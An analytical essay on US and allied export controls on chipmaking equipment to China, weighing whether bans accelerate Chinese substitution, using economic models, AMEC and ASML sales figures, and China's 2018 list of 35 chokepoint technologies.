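In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, ran a series on imported technologies that China could not do without. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in the articles that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought important components abroad because they doubted the quality of those made in China. An export ban gives Chinese suppliers customers, because a fab that can't buy the better foreign tool has to try the Chinese one.

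Fear of a ban can be enough to make a company start replacing American technology. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS, describes how the flash-memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. Since the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has also guaranteed Chinese toolmakers a market by requiring fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers.

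A fab that tries a new tool also helps other fabs, because the toolmaker learns from the tool's faults. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a technology that becomes more productive as more firms adopt it. Each firm ignores the benefit its adoption brings to the others, though their government would take it into account, so a foreign power can pressure firms one at a time into dropping the technology. China's purchasing rule pushes in the opposite direction by making many fabs adopt domestic tools that few wanted to be the first to try.

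Meanwhile, the established supplier loses sales that would have helped pay for its next generation of tools. Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year. Suppliers can also lose sales that are still legal. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now require foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States.

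### Why countries insure themselves too much

A country can prepare for threats before anyone makes them. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues show how this weakens a dominant country, whose power over a foreign firm depends on the firm's access to its inputs:

power = value with access − value without access

If a firm is worth 100 with access and 60 without, the dominant country can demand concessions that cost the firm up to 40. In the model it demands all 40, which leaves the firm with 60. If the firm's government develops a substitute that raises the 60 to 80, the firm keeps 80, even if nobody carries out the threat to cut off access. Governments can therefore gain by subsidising domestic suppliers and restricting the use of foreign ones. The dominant country wants the loss of access to hurt more, so it may sell its products cheaply or insist that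 customers use fewer domestic alternatives.

If one country moves its banks to a domestic payment system to protect itself, the shared system becomes less useful to everyone who stays, and the next country has a stronger reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Each government counts its own gain in security and ignores the cost to others. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest example, every country ends up relying entirely on its own system, and all of them are worse off than if nobody had made threats or prepared for them.

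Chipmaking tools have a weaker network effect but large fixed costs. Suppose a toolmaker spends $4 billion a year on research and sells 400 machines, so each machine has to cover $10 million of that research. If the toolmaker loses a fifth of those sales to a Chinese rival, the amount rises to $12.5 million per machine, and the rival has to pay to repeat much of the same research. One Japanese executive quoted by CSIS already plans duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc.

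Insurance can be cheaper if countries are selective. Clayton and colleagues estimate that diversifying only a few key inputs would cause little overall fragmentation.

American allies may be guarding against future restrictions too. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites New York Fed research that found American firms affected by the controls were not forming new relationships with firms in allied countries. The allied firms may prefer suppliers whose government is less likely to restrict sales to them later, though there could be other explanations.

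### Two views of the export controls

McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, argues for much tighter controls on chipmaking tools. McGuire worked on technology controls at the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Allen also defends the controls, and IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* holds that they have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. Their combined case is:

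1. Advanced chips are central to AI and to modern weapons.
2. Nobody can make them without American and allied tools, and five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment.
3. These tools are so complex that China will need many years to copy them, however hard it tries.
4. China would try anyway, so the United States would preserve little leverage by holding back.
5. The controls therefore buy valuable years at a small cost in later influence.

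Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, take the opposite view:

1. Chinese chipmakers bought American tools as long as they trusted the supply.
2. Broad, unilateral controls destroyed that trust, so they now try to replace every American tool.
3. The business goes to Chinese toolmakers and to those in third countries, which gain money and experience.
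4. American toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research.
5. The controls therefore speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and leave the United States with a smaller lead and, by extension, less to withhold later.

Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers, paid for this second study. Reinsch and colleagues make fairly moderate proposals: limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join multilateral ones. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) objects mainly to restrictions on chips and makes an exception for equipment that is a true chokepoint.

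From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could no longer sell to, while their total Chinese revenue grew by only half. Reinsch and colleagues see such gains by third countries as a reason for the United States to stop acting alone, while McGuire sees them as a reason to extend the American rules to allied companies.

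McGuire's main evidence that the controls worked is that China was two generations behind in advanced logic in 2019 and three by late 2025. Huawei's best AI chip had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and company roadmaps implied that this would fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the controls from that of TSMC's and Nvidia's own progress, but they are evidence against the idea that the controls quickly backfired.

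### When to use a control point and when to hold it

A simple test makes the disagreement clearer. Let h be the yearly harm that a ban does to the target, and v the yearly value of being able to threaten one. Let U be the number of years until the target supplies itself if the ban is used, and H the number if it is held in reserve. Using it is worthwhile if:

h × U > v × (H − U)

Suppose a ban does 10 units of harm a year, the leverage is worth 5 units a year, and the target can supply itself after 8 years if the ban is used or 15 if it is held in reserve. Using the ban does 80 units of harm and gives up seven years of leverage, worth 35 units. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

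| Change in assumptions | Harm done | Leverage lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 35 | Use |
| Harm is only 4 a year | 32 | 35 | Hold |
| Leverage is worth 12 a year | 80 | 84 | Hold |
| Target needs only 4 years if the ban is used | 40 | 55 | Hold |
| Target would need 25 years if it is held | 80 | 85 | Hold |
| Target would need 9 years if it is held | 80 | 5 | Use |
| User also loses 6 a year in sales and retaliation | 32 (net) | 35 | Hold |
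| Harm fades steadily to zero over the 8 years | 40 | 35 | Use, narrowly |
| Leverage disappears as soon as the ban begins | 80 | 75 | Use, narrowly |
| Harm fades and leverage disappears at once | 40 | 75 | Hold |

The original calculation assumes that the user of the control point can still bargain during the ban by offering to lift it, which may be optimistic if the target no longer trusts the supplier. It also assumes that a substitute provides no benefit until it is complete, whereas a real target recovers gradually. Relaxing both assumptions reverses the answer, so the result is less robust than the margin of 80 to 35 suggests.

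The test also gives every year equal weight. A government that expects the most important advances in AI within eight years should give more weight to early harm. If it expects them in years nine to fifteen, a ban that leads to self-supply after eight years would leave it with nothing to withhold in those years.

Allen in effect argues that the controls barely shortened the life of the chokepoint, because China would have replaced foreign tools anyway. Reinsch and colleagues' argument holds only if the controls shortened it a lot. Neither can observe how long the chokepoint would have lasted without the controls, since the United States did impose them.

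### China's plans before the controls

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before October 2022. A national science plan called for it in 2006. In September 2015 a technical roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme set targets for tools: half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state invested in the etching company AMEC in 2015, and the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

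But a plan doesn't make fabs buy the tools. Allen accepts that the American action against the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 made a deep impression on Chinese leaders and executives, and YMTC's replacement programme began the following year. Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* likewise dates the strategy's origins much earlier but its real momentum to American scrutiny of Huawei. The controls probably brought forward some purchases that the plans alone had not produced. Even so, China's first immersion machines entered production about a year and a half after the 2015 target.

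China would also have made progress without the export controls. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers helped Chinese customers install and troubleshoot advanced equipment, and sometimes did research on advanced processes for them. Something similar happened in electric cars, where there were no export controls. Tesla's Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and its suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment without an American ban. Continued sales can therefore shorten H because the buyer learns from the supplier, even though they also give the buyer less reason to look elsewhere.

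### Chinese toolmakers outside lithography

If the 2022 controls greatly accelerated substitution, Chinese toolmakers' sales should have grown faster afterwards. AMEC, which earns most of its revenue from etching tools, is a useful case because it published accounts throughout. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Stock Analysis' *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China (SHA:688012)* (2025), and the 2025 estimate from TrendForce's *China’s Etching Tool Giant AMEC Flags Up to 35% Profit Growth* (2026).

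| Year | AMEC revenue, billion yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.27 | 17% |
| 2021 | 3.11 | 37% |
| 2022 | 4.74 | 53% |
| 2023 | 6.26 | 32% |
| 2024 | 9.07 | 45% |
| 2025 | 12.39 | 37% |

AMEC's revenue grew by an average of 44 percent a year from 2020 to 2022, and by 38 percent from 2022 to 2025. According to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), it has averaged more than 35 percent since 2012. These figures show no jump after the controls, although companies usually find it harder to grow this fast as they get bigger. CSIS also found no jump in research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, which had grown extremely fast since 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. That sample excludes SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, so it may miss some of the work that the controls encouraged.

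Market shares give more support to the critics. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 10 to 15 percent of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, according to estimates in Allen's study, and 35 percent in 2025. Naura rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, and the number of Chinese companies in the top 20 rose from one to three, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Part of the increase in market share may be temporary, because Chinese fabs stockpiled foreign tools in 2023 and 2024, which lowered the domestic share, and then cut their spending in 2025. The two market-share estimates may also be based on different ways of counting equipment.

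Progress has been uneven. Chinese measurement tools have 25 percent of the domestic market, ahead of lithography but well behind etching and deposition. All of these tools faced some export controls, so the controls alone can't explain the difference. Allen cites a Bernstein Research analysis that found the complexity of each market predicted Chinese progress better than the severity of controls did. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) found that Chinese companies advanced most in capital-intensive industries, where the state supported demand, or in new industries without an established leader, whereas lithography has had one for decades.

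A fab can do without foreign tools only when the slowest class of domestic tool is ready:

years to a fully Chinese fab = max(years for etching, deposition, measurement, lithography, …)

If controls cut the wait for etching tools from ten years to five, but lithography tools still take 15, a fab that needs both still waits 15 years. McGuire estimated in 2025 that a fab with only Chinese tools probably couldn't make chips finer than 90 nanometres.

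This partly reconciles the two positions. Applied Materials can lose its Chinese customers for good while the cut formed by ASML and Nikon remains closed. The critics may be right about American toolmakers' sales but wrong about how soon China can make advanced chips by itself. The US government would then depend more on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, however, because fewer of the tools China still needed would be American.

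### ASML's falling share of sales to China

China's share of ASML's equipment sales fell from about 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. The timing suggests that Chinese fabs had stockpiled machines rather than found another supplier. Chinese buyers took 90 immersion machines in 2024, about 70 percent of ASML's worldwide total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. ASML's chief executive had already warned in July 2024 that Chinese customers would need time to digest what they had bought. Aishengna's five machines in 2026 are far too few to have replaced the missing orders.

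Growth elsewhere also reduces China's share. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment were 45 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), the industry association. ASML's revenue should rise by about 36 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If ASML's equipment sales grow at the same rate, China's share of them can fall by two-fifths while sales to China fall by only about 18 percent.

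For now, this boom also protects ASML from the loss of research money that the critics fear. ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it can sell to other customers what it is not allowed to sell to China. A slump would be a better test of whether the critics are right. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, acknowledged on the October earnings call that denying China some tools would give it "a lot more motivation", but he still considered a major Chinese competitor unlikely, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in telling investors this.

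### The 35 technologies on the 2018 list

The *Science and Technology Daily* series is a rare record of what China itself considered hard to replace. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists all 35 technologies, from lithography machines and chip-design software to gas turbines, battery separators and underwater connectors.

Nobody has published an authoritative count of how many of the 35 technologies China has since replaced. Zhang (2025), in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, translates an unnamed Chinese article that claims full or nearly full substitution in more than 21. The article later makes a much weaker claim, that 60 to 70 percent of the list, or 21 to 25 technologies, have seen breakthroughs or "partial progress". It names only ten of the replacements. It also credits SMEE with delivering 28-nanometre immersion machines, although Tom's Hardware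 reports that no fab has ever used one from SMEE.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton, is more cautious. White and Dempsey (2025), in *The vulnerabilities holding back Chinese industry*, report four examples that Chan considers resolved: radio-frequency components, operating systems, battery separators and lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars. Zhang's article counts operating systems as a partial success. It lists the vacuum machines used to make phone screens as replaced, while Chan thinks China is still working on them. Only battery separators and lidar are on both lists of completed replacements. The true total is certainly higher than two, because Chan was giving examples, but probably lower than 21.

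A country may develop a substitute and still rely on imports. In 2011 the Chinese government began funding research into ballpoint pen tips, and a state steelmaker announced success five years and 60 million yuan later. Pen makers were reluctant to switch because the new tips did not suit their Swiss machines or Japanese and German ink. According to the newsletter The Asymmetric, China reportedly still imported 80 percent of its tips years afterwards.

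The list gives only limited evidence about export controls, because the United States never restricted many of the items. China did well in batteries and lidar, where its own car industry was a huge customer. Most of the unsolved problems in Zhang's article are in chip equipment, biotechnology and precision instruments. That pattern fits Rhodium Group's findings better than the theory that bans drive progress.

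### What keeps a control point stable

Buyers' preference for the best tool protects a leading supplier only while they can buy that tool. Until 2022, Washington let China import older equipment and move up to newer types after a delay of several years. This policy kept China behind and gave its fabs little reason to try local machines. Allen thinks the United States can't return to it, because Chinese companies would expect another ban and keep developing substitutes even if Washington lifted every control. If so, lifting the controls wouldn't restore the leverage lost to mistrust, and H − U is smaller for the next restriction than for the first.

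Experience protects suppliers for longer. The Japanese company Nikkiso has 90 percent of the market for a carbon-fibre part that helps aircraft slow down on landing. One of its managers told White and Dempsey that competitors had been trying to catch up for 40 years. Buyers of such parts want proof of durability, which a newcomer can't supply quickly at any price. A Japanese official made the same point about Chinese precision goods, which may need to last 30 years but come from an industry less than 20 years old.

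China's response to the controls may slow this learning. TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030* (2026) reports that China has more than 180 companies making fab equipment, and that leaders of SMIC, Naura and other firms called the country's chip industry "small, fragmented and weak". If guaranteed customers keep dozens of similar toolmakers in business, each learns from fewer machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* adds that local governments and companies exaggerate their progress to win funding, which makes it harder for Beijing to choose among them.

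The leader also keeps improving. If a follower is 15 years behind and covers r years of the leader's past progress in each calendar year, it reaches the leader's present level in 15/r years but catches up with the leader only after 15/(r − 1) years.

| Follower's speed (r) | Years to reach the leader's present level | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Never |
| 1.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 15 |
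| 3 | 5 | 7.5 |

A control point can therefore last much longer against a rival that wants the best tools than against one satisfied with today's. It lasts for less time if physical limits slow the leader down. In lithography, SMEE's r has been far below 1. The best Chinese machine displayed under the 2011–2015 national plan worked at 90 nanometres, according to CSET's *35 key stranglehold technologies*, and the most advanced scanner SMEE was selling in August 2026 was still in the 90-nanometre class.
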